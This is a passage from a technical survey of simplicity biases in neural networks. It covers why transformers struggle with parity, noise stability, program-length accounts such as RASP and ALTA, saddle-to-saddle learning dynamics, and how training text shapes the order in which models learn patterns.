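Here T is the transformer's output, and the average is over strings x and random changes Δ. If the outputs are +1 and −1, and the network is wide compared with its depth, the sharpness on long strings is at least about as(f)/n, however small the change to the weights. For parity, as(f)/n equals 1. A model that answered 0 to every string would also differ from parity by 1 on this measure, so a tiny change to the weights does as much damage, on average, as replacing every output with 0. For majority, as(f)/n falls toward zero as n grows, so the theorem does not predict this problem.

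The blowup explains the fragility because large amplification requires all the entries of some vector to be almost equal. A vector with d entries can move away from equality in d − 1 independent directions, so a random disturbance nearly always spreads the entries out and reduces the amplification. The transformer then computes a much less sensitive function. The theorem requires d to be more than 12 times the number of layers, which ordinary language models easily satisfy. LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32 layers and vectors with 4,096 entries.

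Solutions for parity are thus isolated points in weight space, so training is unlikely to find them. Weights that are slightly off can also give correct answers for 20-bit strings but wrong ones for much longer strings, because the same error in the weights reduces accuracy more as the strings get longer.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length, and discarded the runs that failed to learn. In the remaining runs, sharpness rose steadily with length for parity. Sharpness was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for the three other functions, which were majority, copying the first bit and computing the mean. Averaged over 39 successful runs on 25-bit parity, the loss dropped to zero at the same time as sharpness increased rapidly.

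Hahn and Rofin also created random functions of ten bits and trained transformers on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. When the trained models were run on all 1,024 strings, the functions they computed had lower average sensitivity than the originals, and sensitivity fell further when there were fewer training strings. New transformers trained on all the values of these extrapolated functions also ended in flatter regions of the loss landscape than those trained on all the values of the originals. This supports a link between flatness and how a transformer fills in missing answers, but it is much less certain that flatness leads to good generalization on real data.

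*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* strengthens the argument by looking at individual strings instead of the average. It proves that, for long enough inputs, a transformer with random weights almost surely has some strings where no single bit flip changes the output. Parity has no such strings, so the weights that compute it at all lengths occupy zero volume. A function picked at random has such a string only about 63% of the time, so the result isn't just due to the number of insensitive functions. Majority has exponentially many such strings, and the paper conjectures that the weights that compute it occupy positive volume.

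The same paper also qualifies the claim that transformers can express parity. If ε is positive, each layer can amplify by at most 1/√ε, or about 316 for ε = 0.00001. On long enough strings, averaging shrinks the signal by more than the layers can amplify it, and a fixed transformer cannot compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin of confidence. Solutions for every length therefore exist only if ε is allowed to go to zero. This is no obstacle at limited lengths, since Hahn and Rofin's models learned parity on up to 30 bits.

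These proofs apply in the limit of very long strings and don't give a good estimate of the length at which the difficulty begins. They also cover encoders, in which every position can use the whole string. In a GPT-style model, each position can use only the tokens up to that point, and Hahn and Rofin leave open whether such models face different limits. The proofs also don't establish how the weights change during training.

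### Transformers against recurrent networks

Bhattamishra and colleagues had already found the corresponding pattern in experiments with random labels, where transformers ended with less sensitive functions than LSTMs did. They then asked whether this difference would help on sparse functions, which depend on only a few of the input bits. The parity of 4 bits out of 40 has an average sensitivity of 4, compared with 40 for full parity. It is still hard to learn because the learner has to find which of 91,390 possible groups of four bits matters.

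With 30,000 training strings and extensive tuning of both architectures, the results for the two kinds of parity were opposite:

| Task | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | Struggle even to fit the training data | Generalize well |
| Parity of 4 bits out of 40 | Generalize well | 100% on training strings, about 50% on new ones |
| Random function of 5 bits out of 50, 10% of labels wrong | Perfect on all ten data sets | Struggle to exceed 75% on new strings |
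| Majority of 5 bits out of up to 200, 10–30% of labels wrong | Near-perfect | Below 75% on the longer strings |

Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on sparse parities with between 5% and 20% of the training labels flipped. The transformers' training accuracy leveled off at the share of correct labels, which means that they had learned the rule without fitting the wrong labels. Some of them began to memorize the wrong labels much later. The LSTMs fitted every label, including the wrong ones, and performed at chance on new strings.

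The transformers' advantage has limits. They could learn the four-bit parity from 2,500 examples but memorized the data in every run with 1,000, and they did not generalize well on functions of 5 bits out of 100. On strings of up to 20 bits, both architectures learned both kinds of parity. Bhattamishra and colleagues do not treat low sensitivity as a direct explanation of the transformers' success on sparse parities. They do not know how the transformers find the relevant bits or why the LSTMs fail to find them.

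A preference for insensitive functions can also lead to the wrong answer. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) adds the noise to the input bits rather than to the labels. In this setting, LSTMs generally fail and transformers succeed on only some functions. The paper argues that the transformers fail because of this preference, and that a learner that preferred sensitive functions could in principle learn the functions they fail on.

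Evidence from real data is less consistent. In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model's output changes when random noise replaces or alters individual input tokens. They report lower sensitivity for transformers than for LSTMs, plain feed-forward networks and two types of convolutional network, across vision and language tasks. Lower sensitivity went with greater robustness and flatter minima, which is consistent with Hahn and Rofin's theory, and lowering transformers' sensitivity further made them more robust. But on two film-review datasets, Bhattamishra and colleagues did not find that transformers consistently learned less sensitive functions than LSTMs. They also found no difference in performance between the two on variable-length versions of the sparse tasks. The contrast between the architectures is clear for fixed-length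 bit strings, but for text it seems to depend on the task.

Low sensitivity probably suits most text. The sentiment of a review often depends on a few words, and models learn it in only a few passes through the data. When Bhattamishra and colleagues gave the same reviews random labels, which makes the target far more sensitive, the models took much longer to fit the labels.

### Noise stability as a replacement

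*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* raises a second objection to average sensitivity, besides the difficulty with real-valued functions. It starts from a theorem that functions with low average sensitivity depend mostly on a limited number of inputs. For texts of 256 tokens, the theorem allows up to 1,024 tokens that each have at least a tenth of the total influence on the output, but the paper finds only 5 to 10 such tokens in GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma. This comparison is weak support for the objection, because a limit of 1,024 can't constrain a text of 256 tokens, and no more than ten tokens can ever have a tenth of the total each. The concentration of influence in a few tokens is stronger evidence than the gap between the two numbers.

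The proposed replacement disturbs every input at once. If X is a random input and Z is independent random noise, the noise stability of f is

Stab(f) = E[f(X) f(Y)], with Y = ρX + √(1 − ρ²) Z

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the disturbed input Y resembles X. For bits, the equivalent is to redraw each bit at random with probability 1 − ρ. At ρ = 0.9, copying the first of three bits has a stability of 0.90, majority 0.86 and parity 0.73. For the parity of 40 bits it is only about 0.01.

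These figures follow from the formulas for the three functions in the first section. A product of k variables contributes its squared coefficient times ρ^k to noise stability, and its squared coefficient times k to average sensitivity. For slight noise, the loss of stability is approximately (1 − ρ) times the average sensitivity, so Hahn and Rofin's conclusions don't depend on which measure they use.

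Noise stability, the newer measure, extends naturally to real-valued functions and gives tighter bounds. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* uses both this and the older measure to bound how much of a model's behavior depends on interactions of 15 or more tokens. The bound from noise stability was lower for all four models tested, by a factor of two for BERT and more than nine for RoBERTa.

The paper also turns the measure into a regularizer, an extra term in the loss that favors stable functions. At each step, the model receives a training input and a copy with some tokens replaced at random. The extra term lowers the loss when the model gives high probability to the same answers for both. The researchers tried the regularizer on tasks that show "grokking", where performance on new examples improves suddenly after a long period without progress.

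| Task | Effect of the regularizer, by the paper's figures |
|---|---|
| Addition modulo 113 | About 3,300 steps instead of 4,500 |
| Parity of 2 or 3 bits out of up to 100, some labels wrong | About 35% faster |
| Predicting the next token in WikiText-2 | About 75% fewer steps to high validation accuracy |

The paper reports the first result as a 36% acceleration, which is correct for speed, but the number of steps fell by 27%. Each step also takes more compute because the model processes the second copy. If an ordinary training step takes about as much compute as three forward passes (a common estimate), one extra pass adds a third, and the saving on modular addition almost disappears. The saving on WikiText-2 would still be substantial. The WikiText-2 result is more interesting for language models, although the dataset is tiny by pretraining standards.

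Oddly, the regularizer speeds up learning of sparse parity, even though it favors more stable functions. Sparse parity is less stable than the functions a transformer starts with, so an ordinary transformer becomes less stable as it learns the task. The paper describes the speedup as unexpected and does not fully explain it.

### Short programs as a rival account

Another account measures simplicity by program length in RASP, a language designed to resemble a transformer, which Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. For each position in its input, a RASP program can select which positions to draw on and combine their values, much as an attention head does. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses a restricted version, RASP-L, to predict when a transformer trained on short inputs will succeed on longer ones. As summarized in *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024), the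 conjecture is that a transformer tends toward the behavior of the simplest RASP program that fits the training data.

RASP-L has no loops or branches, so it can't express the short parity program that reads one bit at a time. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarizes earlier findings that transformers generalize to longer inputs on counting, sorting, finding the most frequent token and copying sequences without repeated tokens, all of which have RASP-L programs. They have difficulty with parity, addition and copying arbitrary sequences, for which no RASP-L program is known.

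Sensitivity and program length therefore both predict that transformers find parity hard. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* separates the two accounts with an example where transformers don't learn the function built from products of the fewest variables, but do behave as the RASP conjecture predicts. Hahn and Rofin attribute a preference for such functions to low sensitivity. But their theorem only penalizes functions that rely heavily on products of very many variables, so the example refutes a strict preference for the fewest variables, not the theorem.

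A more serious problem for the conjecture is that parity has another short program, which counts the ones and then checks whether the count is odd. According to Shaw and colleagues, the 2023 paper excluded this program on intuitive grounds. Their experiments suggest that, of the programs for parity, transformers come closest to learning this one.

Shaw and colleagues built ALTA, a programming language with loops, and a compiler that turns ALTA programs into transformer weights. They compared two ways to compute parity, which is whether the number of ones in the input is odd. A sequential program has 7 rules but needs many layers, because it passes a running answer from each position to the next, one position per layer. A counting program adds up the ones with a single attention head and then looks up the answer for that total. It needs one layer but 31 rules, because each possible total requires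 its own entry.

The programs generalize differently when a model learns only the rules that its training data require. If the training strings have up to 20 bits, the sequential program works at every length, but the counting program works on longer strings only if they contain no more ones than the model saw in training. Shaw and colleagues trained several transformer variants on such strings and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. All behaved like the counting program, even though some had enough layers to run the sequential one.

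In this case the transformers favored the program with the fewest layers over the one with the fewest rules. A test on SCAN, a data set for translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, was consistent with this. The ALTA solution uses many small steps and up to 512 layers, but trained models with as many layers generalized poorly, and adding layers didn't help. These tests compare only answers, so the trained models may not actually count. Still, one would expect an architecture that averages over positions to count, and counting requires telling apart averages that differ by 1/n.

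### Writing out the steps

A transformer can avoid the problem by writing down intermediate results in a scratchpad or chain of thought. For the string 1011, it writes the running parities 1, 1, 0, 1. Each new entry depends on only two bits, the previous entry and the next bit of the input, so its sensitivity is 2 whatever the length of the string. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step is likewise bounded for any process that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input.

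In a transformer trained to produce these running parities, sharpness stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits, ten times the greatest length in the single-pass experiments. The model still has to find the right two bits among hundreds, but an attention head can do that with a few large scores. The function from input to final answer is as sensitive as before, but no single pass through the network has to compute all of it.

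Shaw and colleagues obtained a similar result without any written steps. They trained part of a transformer to reproduce the intermediate values of the sequential program, layer by layer, and compiled the remaining weights directly. The resulting model generalized to all the lengths they tested. So the architecture could represent a sequential solution and learn it when trained on the intermediate values, but did not find it from inputs and final answers alone.

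Such guidance requires someone to supply the intermediate steps for training, and writing them out takes extra computation each time the model runs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* instead repeats the same layers as many times as the problem requires. It trains the model on final answers only, but tells it how many repetitions to use. The looped model did better on longer inputs than the paper's baselines. Like the scratchpad, looping lets the number of computing steps grow with the length of the string, which is the condition Hahn and Rofin identify for overcoming the limit.

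## Why gradient descent learns simple solutions first

When a small network trains from small random weights, its loss often falls in steps, with long, almost flat stretches between sudden drops. Zhang and colleagues trace these steps to a series of saddle points, each corresponding to a solution with more effective units than the one before. Depending on the architecture, this means a higher rank, more kinks, more attention heads or, in convolutional networks, more kernels, the small filters that the network slides across an image.

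Later work builds on *Exact Solutions to the Nonlinear Dynamics of Learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2014), which solved the equations that describe how deep linear networks train. These networks have several layers but no activation function, so they can compute only linear functions of the input. Their training is still nonlinear because the output depends on products of weights.

The smallest example has one input, one hidden unit and one output. The network multiplies its input by u and then by v, and the right answer is to multiply it by s. If the average squared input is 1, the loss is ½(s − uv)², and gradient descent with very small steps changes the weights at the rates

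du/dt = v(s − uv)
dv/dt = u(s − uv)

Each weight changes at a rate proportional to the other, so neither moves at u = v = 0. For positive s, that point is a saddle because the loss falls if both weights grow with the same sign and rises if their signs differ.

Suppose s = 1 and both weights start at 0.001. The product uv takes about 4.6 units of time to reach 1% of its target, and another 4.6 to get from 1% to 99%. The loss falls by 2% in the first period and by almost all the rest in the second. A larger s makes both periods shorter. A network with many inputs and outputs has many such products, each with its own s. *Neural networks* (2023) summarizes the 2014 result as showing that deep linear networks learn these products one after another.

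### Small networks inside large ones

Zhang and colleagues extend this account to other architectures, starting with a fact about the loss landscape. If we train a network with one hidden unit until its gradient is zero, then add a second unit whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, the larger network computes the same function and its gradient is still zero. The new incoming weights don't move because the outgoing weights are zero, and the outgoing weights don't move because the unit outputs zero. But two units can usually fit the data better than one, so some direction lowers the loss, which makes the small network's best solution a saddle point for the larger network.

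This construction needs a unit that outputs zero when its weights are zero, which rules out some activation functions. Another construction, which works for any activation function, copies an existing unit and splits its outgoing weights between the two copies, say 30% and 70%. Fukumizu and Amari described both constructions in 2000 for ordinary two-layer networks. Zhang and colleagues prove that both also work for convolutional and attention layers, and for deep networks. They add two more constructions, in which a new ReLU unit is a rescaled copy of an old one or a new linear unit is any combination of the old ones. In their experiments, the saddles that training approached had zero, rescaled or combined units.

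The same symmetry between units creates paths from one saddle to the next. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical throughout training. A unit with zero weights stays at zero. In a ReLU network, units with proportional weights stay proportional, and in a linear network, a unit that is a combination of others stays a combination of them. Each of these relations makes the network equivalent to a network with one fewer unit. The region of weight space where a relation holds is an invariant manifold, meaning that gradient descent never leaves it once inside.

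Suppose a network is at the saddle with one effective unit, and a small push moves one of the zero units away from zero while the rest stay at zero. The network has two effective units from then on. Gradient descent takes it to a point where a two-unit network has zero gradient. This point is the next saddle, or the end of training if two units are enough to fit the data.

Random weights never lie exactly on one of these paths, so the paths can explain the stages only if something brings the weights close to them. Zhang and colleagues find that small initial weights do this, by different mechanisms in linear networks and in attention.

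### Linear networks: the data set the order

Take a two-layer linear network in which hidden unit i has incoming weights u_i and outgoing weights v_i, both vectors. The network computes

f(x) = Wx, where W = Σ v_i u_iᵀ

For squared error and very small steps, the weights change at the rates

dv_i/dt = (C − WM) u_i
du_i/dt = (C − WM)ᵀ v_i

where C is the average of yxᵀ over the training data, which records how outputs go with inputs, and M is the average of xxᵀ. If the initial weights have size ε, W has size ε², so WM is negligible at first and C alone drives the growth.

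A singular value decomposition splits C into pairs of patterns:

C = Σ s_k q_k r_kᵀ

Each r_k is a pattern in the input, q_k is the pattern in the output that goes with it, and s_k is the strength of the link between them. For example, if the inputs are living things and the outputs are their properties, the strongest pair might separate animals from plants, and a weaker pair might separate birds from fish.

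Let a be the part of v_i that lies along q_k, and b the part of u_i along r_k. Then da/dt = s_k b and db/dt = s_k a. The sum a + b grows as e^(s_k t), while the difference a − b shrinks as e^(−s_k t) and soon stops mattering. So a direction that starts at size ε has size ε·e^(s_k t) at time t. The strongest direction reaches size 1 at

T = ln(1/ε) / s1

and at that moment the next strongest has size

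ε · e^(s2 T) = ε^(1 − s2/s1)

How distinct the stages are therefore depends on the ratio of the two strengths and on the size of the initial weights:

| Initial size ε | s1 | s2 | Size of the second direction when the first reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.001 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.53 |
| 0.000001 | 2 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.000001 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.28 |

The network's output depends on the product of incoming and outgoing weights, so the second direction's share of the function is roughly the square of these numbers. In the first row that share is about 0.1%, so the network has learned practically nothing but one pattern. In the second row it is 28%, so the two patterns are hardly learned in separate stages. With strengths of 1.1 and 1, the initial weights would have to be about 3 × 10^−17 to separate the two patterns as clearly as in the first row.

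Every hidden unit obeys the same equations, so they all grow along the same pair of patterns. W then has approximately rank one, even though every unit has nonzero weights, so the network is close to the path with one effective unit. Growth along the first pair stops when WM cancels that part of C. The loss levels off, and the rest of C drives the same process for the next pair. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the network learns the second pair at about time ln(1/ε)/s2. With ε = 0.001 and s2 = 1, that time is 6.9. The network learns the first pair at time 3.5 if s1 = 2, and at 6.3 if s1 = 1.1.

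Zhang and colleagues checked this on real images by training two-layer linear and ReLU networks, each with 1,000 hidden units, to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart. The loss curves were noisier than on artificial data but still had clear plateaus, and each drop coincided with the growth of one more singular value in the first layer's weights. The strength that governs the second plateau is 3.90 for the digits 0 and 1 but only 1.38 for 3 and 5, which look more alike, and the second plateau was correspondingly longer for 3 and 5.

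The order of learning can also determine the final solution. If the best solution with two effective units already fits the training data, no change to the weights can lower the loss further, and training stops there even if the network has a thousand units. In this idealized case, gradient descent works like a search that tries solutions with few effective units first and stops at the first one that fits.

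Gradient descent can also settle on the wrong feature. In earlier work on linear networks with two kinds of input, such as pictures and sound, Zhang and colleagues found a saddle point where the loss plateaus and the network uses only the kind it learned faster. If training stops there, the model ignores the other kind. Other groups found that in some two-layer ReLU networks, neurons align with a few directions early in training, and this prevents the network from reaching the lowest loss.

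### Attention: chance sets the order

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the step that turns a head's scores into proportions. Each head multiplies three sets of weights together: the query and key weights, which produce the scores, and the value weights, which determine what the head passes on. With three factors instead of two, each weight grows at a rate proportional to the product of two others. The simplest equation of this kind is

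dv/dt = v², with the solution v(t) = 1 / (1/v(0) − t)

Suppose two heads start at 0.002 and 0.001. The first reaches 1 at time 499, when the second is still at 0.002, so a small head start becomes a large lead. If the heads grew exponentially, as in a linear network (dv/dt = v), the second would be at 0.5 when the first reached 1. In the full model, Zhang and colleagues derive that when one head reaches order 1, all the others are still of order ε.

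When one head has large weights and many others are near zero, the network is again close to the path with one effective unit. After the first drop in the loss, the remaining heads are in the same position as before, and another one grows. Zhang and colleagues tested this with ten heads on prompts with 32 worked examples of a random linear rule. They restricted the heads so that a full solution needed two. During the middle plateau one head had large weights, and at the end two did.

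Both kinds of network thus add units one at a time, but for different reasons. In the linear network, the data determine which pattern is learned first, and all units contribute to learning it. In linear attention, the random initial weights largely determine which head grows first. In the version of their paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Zhang and colleagues add that stages caused by the data produce low-rank weights spread over all the units, while stages caused by initialization produce sparse weights, with most units near zero. Sparse networks should be easier to prune, because deleting the near-zero units would not change the output much.

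### What changes the stages

The two mechanisms lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues confirmed in simulations with three patterns to learn.

| Change | Linear network | Linear attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Patterns closer in strength | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
| Patterns of equal strength | Only the initial plateau remains | Several plateaus remain |
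| Larger random initial weights | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |

More heads shorten the plateaus because the largest of many random numbers tend to lie close together. In the simplified equation, if two heads start at 0.001 and 0.0009, the second is at about 0.009 when the first reaches 1. If they start at 0.001 and 0.00099, the second is already at 0.09 by then. Adding heads therefore speeds up learning in linear attention, whereas adding neurons to a linear network does not. Zhang and colleagues used 10 heads for their demonstration instead of the 50 units they gave most other architectures, because more heads would have made the plateaus very short.

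As the initial weights get larger, training passes farther from each saddle and the plateaus in the loss fade. At intermediate sizes, the network still learns solutions of roughly increasing complexity, even when the plateaus have disappeared.

Training doesn't have to start from small weights either. Zhang and colleagues started linear networks from large weights of low rank, plus a small random disturbance. The loss fell quickly at first, because the weights were far from the saddle at zero, and then showed the usual plateaus and drops. This pattern depends on starting close to a path with fewer effective units than the task requires. If training starts near a path with exactly the right number, the loss falls smoothly and the final solution still has low rank.

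The activation function also matters. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so a tanh network with small weights at first behaves like a linear one and develops rank-one weights. But tanh bends as its input grows, so units with proportional weights do not stay proportional. The network then has no path that keeps it close to a one-unit solution, and the theory cannot predict what happens after the first drop in the loss. The same problem arises in the feed-forward layers of many language models, including GPT-2, that use GELU. GELU's output is about half its input when the input is very small, but this ratio changes as the input grows.

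### Deeper networks

The results about saddles and paths hold at any depth, but Zhang and colleagues analyze how the weights grow only for two-layer networks. In their experiments, several three-layer networks, a small linear transformer, and four-layer networks with residual connections also learned in stages. The residual networks learned faster when their connections bypassed more layers, because the bypassed layers could stay near zero while the others grew. A transformer might therefore become more complex by starting to use more layers as well as more heads. Zhang and colleagues note that this would fit a finding that large transformers, given a little fine-tuning, keep their performance after losing up to half of their deeper layers.

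In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) examined how deep ReLU networks leave the saddle at zero. ReLU has a kink there, so the usual approximation around a saddle fails. They used a scaling rule instead. Near zero, doubling all of an L-layer network's weights multiplies the change in the loss by 2^L. While the weights are tiny, their proportions change much faster than their overall size. The proportions settle into an "escape direction", and the weights then grow along it.

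Bantzis and colleagues prove that, for the fastest escape direction, deeper layers are closer to rank one. In layer ℓ, the largest singular value is at least ℓ^(1/4) times any other, up to a constant that depends on the data. This factor grows slowly, reaching 2 at layer 16 and 3 at layer 81. The constant weakens the result further. The paper's bound on how much of a layer's weight lies outside the leading direction is informative only beyond layer 81c², where c depends on the data. If c is 2, that means layer 324.

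The experiments are more persuasive at realistic depths. Bantzis and colleagues trained a six-layer network on handwritten digits. After the first saddle, every layer had one dominant singular value, most clearly in layers four to six, and a second appeared toward the end of training. The plateaus were more distinct with six layers than with four, which suggests that clear stages in ReLU networks may require depth as well as small initial weights.

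They also found a case where a network does not start with the lowest rank. Their data set has eight points evenly spaced around a circle, with targets that alternate in sign. In a three-layer ReLU network, the best escape direction with rank one in every layer has a speed of 0.414, while a direction with rank two in the first layer has a speed of 0.5. Networks trained by a version of gradient descent found the faster direction, and wider networks found it more often.

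Bantzis and colleagues therefore propose a different measure for deep ReLU networks, the bottleneck rank. This is the smallest k for which the network's function can be computed in two steps with only k numbers passed between them. They conjecture that gradient descent raises the bottleneck rank step by step, but they prove results only for the first escape. Any function with a single output number has a bottleneck rank of at most one, however intricate it is, so the measure can distinguish simple from complex functions only when there are several outputs.

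### A language with two rules

In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) tracked a small transformer as it learned an artificial language. Every string in the language follows two rules: all a's come before all b's, and there are equally many of each. They measured the probability that the model gave to every eight-letter string at the start of training, partway through and at the end.

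The probability was spread roughly evenly at first. It then shifted to strings in which the a's came before the b's, whatever their numbers, and only later concentrated on the string that also had equal numbers of both. Mészáros and colleagues found this consistent with a bias toward low Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that only puts the letters in order can be shorter than one that also counts them. They acknowledge that this argument is informal, but interaction order gives the same ranking. The ordering rule can be checked by looking at neighboring pairs, since it only requires that no b is directly followed by an a, while the counting rule involves the whole string.

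A model could also learn the ordering rule before the counting rule without any preference for simplicity, if it starts with whatever most improves its predictions. Of the 256 possible eight-letter strings, 9 obey the ordering rule, 70 obey the counting rule and only one obeys both, so learning the ordering rule excludes more wrong strings. Testing a language whose simpler rule excludes fewer strings would help to separate the two explanations.

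The model learned the rules partly separately. Mészáros and colleagues gave it prompts such as "bbaab", which already break the ordering rule, and checked how it continued them. Taking the best result during each training run, the transformer made the numbers of a's and b's equal about 66% of the time, compared with 15% by chance and 38% for an LSTM. It kept its own continuation in order every time. It had learned the ordering rule first, and it also applied that rule more reliably outside the training data.

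In this experiment, a transformer learns simpler rules first, as the theory of saddles predicts. But Mészáros and colleagues explain this by program length, and a short program need not correspond to few attention heads. To connect the two explanations, someone would have to count the effective heads when the model has learned only the ordering rule.

### From two layers to language models

Even for small networks, much of the theory remains unproved. According to Zhang and colleagues, proofs cover the entire course of training only for diagonal linear networks, where each input has its own chain of weights, and only in the limit of very small initial weights. For ordinary linear networks, the 2014 analysis assumed that the initial weights were already aligned with the patterns in the data. Without such assumptions, researchers understand well how training approaches the first nonzero saddle,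 but not how it approaches later ones. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the full sequence in deeper networks as an open problem.

It is hard to predict which saddles training will approach, partly because there are so many. A linear network with ten patterns to learn has 45 saddles with two effective units, one for each pair of patterns. The growth rates suggest which of these training will approach, but Zhang and colleagues call the general question a nontrivial open problem. Their argument that the weights stay close enough to a path to reach the next saddle is also heuristic, because nobody has worked out how close they must stay.

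Language models depart from the assumptions in several ways. Their attention uses a softmax, so a head whose scores are all zero still averages over every position, whereas a linear head would output zero. Training takes steps of finite size on random batches. It also generally uses optimizers such as Adam or Muon, which rescale the updates, so the growth rates derived for plain gradient descent may not apply.

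Large models also often have smooth loss curves. They could still be learning in stages, because many overlapping stages would produce a smooth curve. Suppose the strengths of the patterns fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, each pattern grows independently, and the initial weights have size 0.001. When the first pattern reaches size 1, the second is only at 0.03, so their stages are clearly separate. When the tenth reaches size 1, the eleventh is already at 0.53, so their stages overlap. Only the first few drops in the loss would be visible, although the network would still learn the strong patterns before the weak ones.

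But a smooth loss curve is just as compatible with a mechanism that involves no saddles. If the initial weights are large enough, they barely move during training, and the network's output is almost linear in its weights. In this "kernel regime", the error along each direction shrinks exponentially at its own rate, usually fastest for smooth functions, so the network again learns simple patterns early. Unlike a network that passes near saddles, it doesn't add effective units along the way. The loss curve alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so researchers would need to measure properties of the weights during training, such as the rank of each layer or the number of active heads.

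The account of where training ends also has to change for language models. A small network can stop adding units once it fits its data perfectly, but a language model never predicts its text perfectly, so there is nearly always some weaker pattern left to learn. Longer training would then keep adding complexity, and the preference for simple solutions would show up mainly in what the model learns early and in the rare or intricate patterns it has not learned when training stops.

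## What the training text contributes

Even in the linear networks of the last section, the training data influences the order of learning. A pattern's strength is an average over the training examples, so a pattern that appears in twice as many examples is, other things being equal, twice as strong, and the network learns it sooner. In ordinary text, a few patterns are very common, many more are rare, and the common ones tend to be simple. A language model could therefore learn simple patterns first just because they are frequent.

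Training on text has a large effect, since the pretrained GPT-2 models that Goldblum and colleagues tested produced far simpler sequences than the untrained ones. But pretraining combines the text with gradient descent, so that comparison can't show how much each contributes. To study the text's contribution, researchers have tested models on altered text and controlled how often a given pattern appears in the training data.

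### Single tokens, pairs and longer combinations

Belrose and colleagues studied Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. Its developers published copies of each model from many points during training. The researchers counted how often each token and each pair of adjacent tokens occurs in Pythia's training text, then generated artificial text with the same frequencies but no other structure. In the single-token version, every token is drawn independently. In the token-pair version, each token depends only on the one before it.

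The models' loss on both kinds of artificial text fell steeply to a low point between steps 64 and 256, earlier for single tokens than for pairs. It then rose until about step 1,024, probably because the models had begun to rely on patterns that real text contains and the artificial text lacks. The random starting weights made little difference to these curves.

The loss on the artificial text then fell again, which Belrose and colleagues attribute to in-context learning. A model can use the first part of a sequence to detect that only simple statistics apply, and adjust its predictions for the rest. Consistent with this, the 12-billion-weight model's loss late in training declined from the beginning to the end of each artificial sequence. The smallest models got worse on the artificial text again toward the end of training. Belrose and colleagues speculate that these models have too little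 capacity to retain the early statistics once they learn more sophisticated patterns.

They also give an informal reason to expect this order. A network's average loss can be written as a sum of terms, each a statistic of the data multiplied by how strongly the loss responds to that statistic. They prove that for text, these statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and larger combinations. Terms that involve k values at once shrink roughly like 1/k!, which is 1/2 for pairs and about one in 3.6 million for groups of ten. Low-order statistics should therefore dominate the loss at the start of training if the untrained network responds smoothly to its input.

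Rende and colleagues extended the test beyond pairs. Every combination of nine tokens in a large collection of text cannot feasibly be counted, so they trained restricted transformers that can represent interactions only among a known maximum number of tokens. The attention heads in these models mix positions in fixed proportions regardless of the tokens, and the network squares the signals between layers, which doubles the number of tokens that can act jointly each time. A model with n layers can therefore capture interactions among 2^(n−1) tokens plus the one it predicts, so the limits are 3, 9 and 33 tokens for two, four and six layers.

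They made the altered text from 620 passages in TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. They replaced one token at a time with a suggestion from a restricted model, using a standard sampling rule to accept or reject each change. After 20 passes, the three-token version contained phrases such as "very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". They then trained an ordinary four-layer BERT-style transformer on the real stories and tested it on each version as training progressed.

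| Largest interaction kept in the text | When the model stopped improving on it |
|---|---|
| 3 tokens | After about 10,000 steps |
| 9 tokens | After about 30,000 steps |
| 33 tokens | Still improving at 100,000 steps |
| No set limit (text sampled from a BERT-type model) | Still improving at 100,000 steps |

The loss began to fall at about step 5,000, and for the next thousand steps it was almost the same on every version. So the early progress came from patterns that even the three-token version preserves. Rende and colleagues found the same sequence on Wikipedia text. They also tested a small GPT-type model, which stopped improving on the low-order versions within 500 steps and kept improving on the higher-order ones until training ended. Its ordinary loss curve showed one continuous decline, so a model can learn in stages without visible steps in its loss.

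Rende and colleagues trained a restricted three-layer model on artificial sequences in which tokens interact in groups of four. The loss plateaued first at the level of the best description that uses only pairs of tokens, then at the level of the best three-token description. They also analyzed a simplified two-layer model mathematically and found that the structure of the data determines whether it learns more than pairs. If the data contain nothing beyond pairs, a tiny penalty on large weights shrinks the weights that could capture larger groups to zero. Correlations among three tokens can make the pairs-only solution unstable, and these weights then grow.

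The altered stories may still contain traces of the originals, although 70 passes gave much the same results as 20. A bigger problem for interpreting both studies is that low-order patterns are also more frequent. A combination of nine tokens can't occur more often than any of the 36 pairs within it, so a model always gets at least as many examples of each pair as of the whole combination. This is true of any text, and testing on altered versions can't remove the problem.

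### Bits for the rule and bits for the data

Description length gives a way to calculate how much evidence a complex pattern needs before it is worth learning. Suppose rule A takes 10 bits to state and wastes 0.30 bits per example, while rule B takes 100 bits and wastes 0.05. B takes 90 more bits to state but saves 0.25 bits per example, so its total description is shorter after 90/0.25 = 360 examples. A third rule, C, that takes 600 bits to state and wastes only 0.01 bits per example would need 500/0.04 = 12,500 examples to overtake B.

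| Examples | Total bits, rule A | Total bits, rule B | Total bits, rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 105 | 601 |
| 360 | 118 | 118 | 604 |
| 1,000 | 310 | 150 | 610 |
| 12,500 | 3,760 | 725 | 725 |
| 100,000 | 30,010 | 5,100 | 1,600 |

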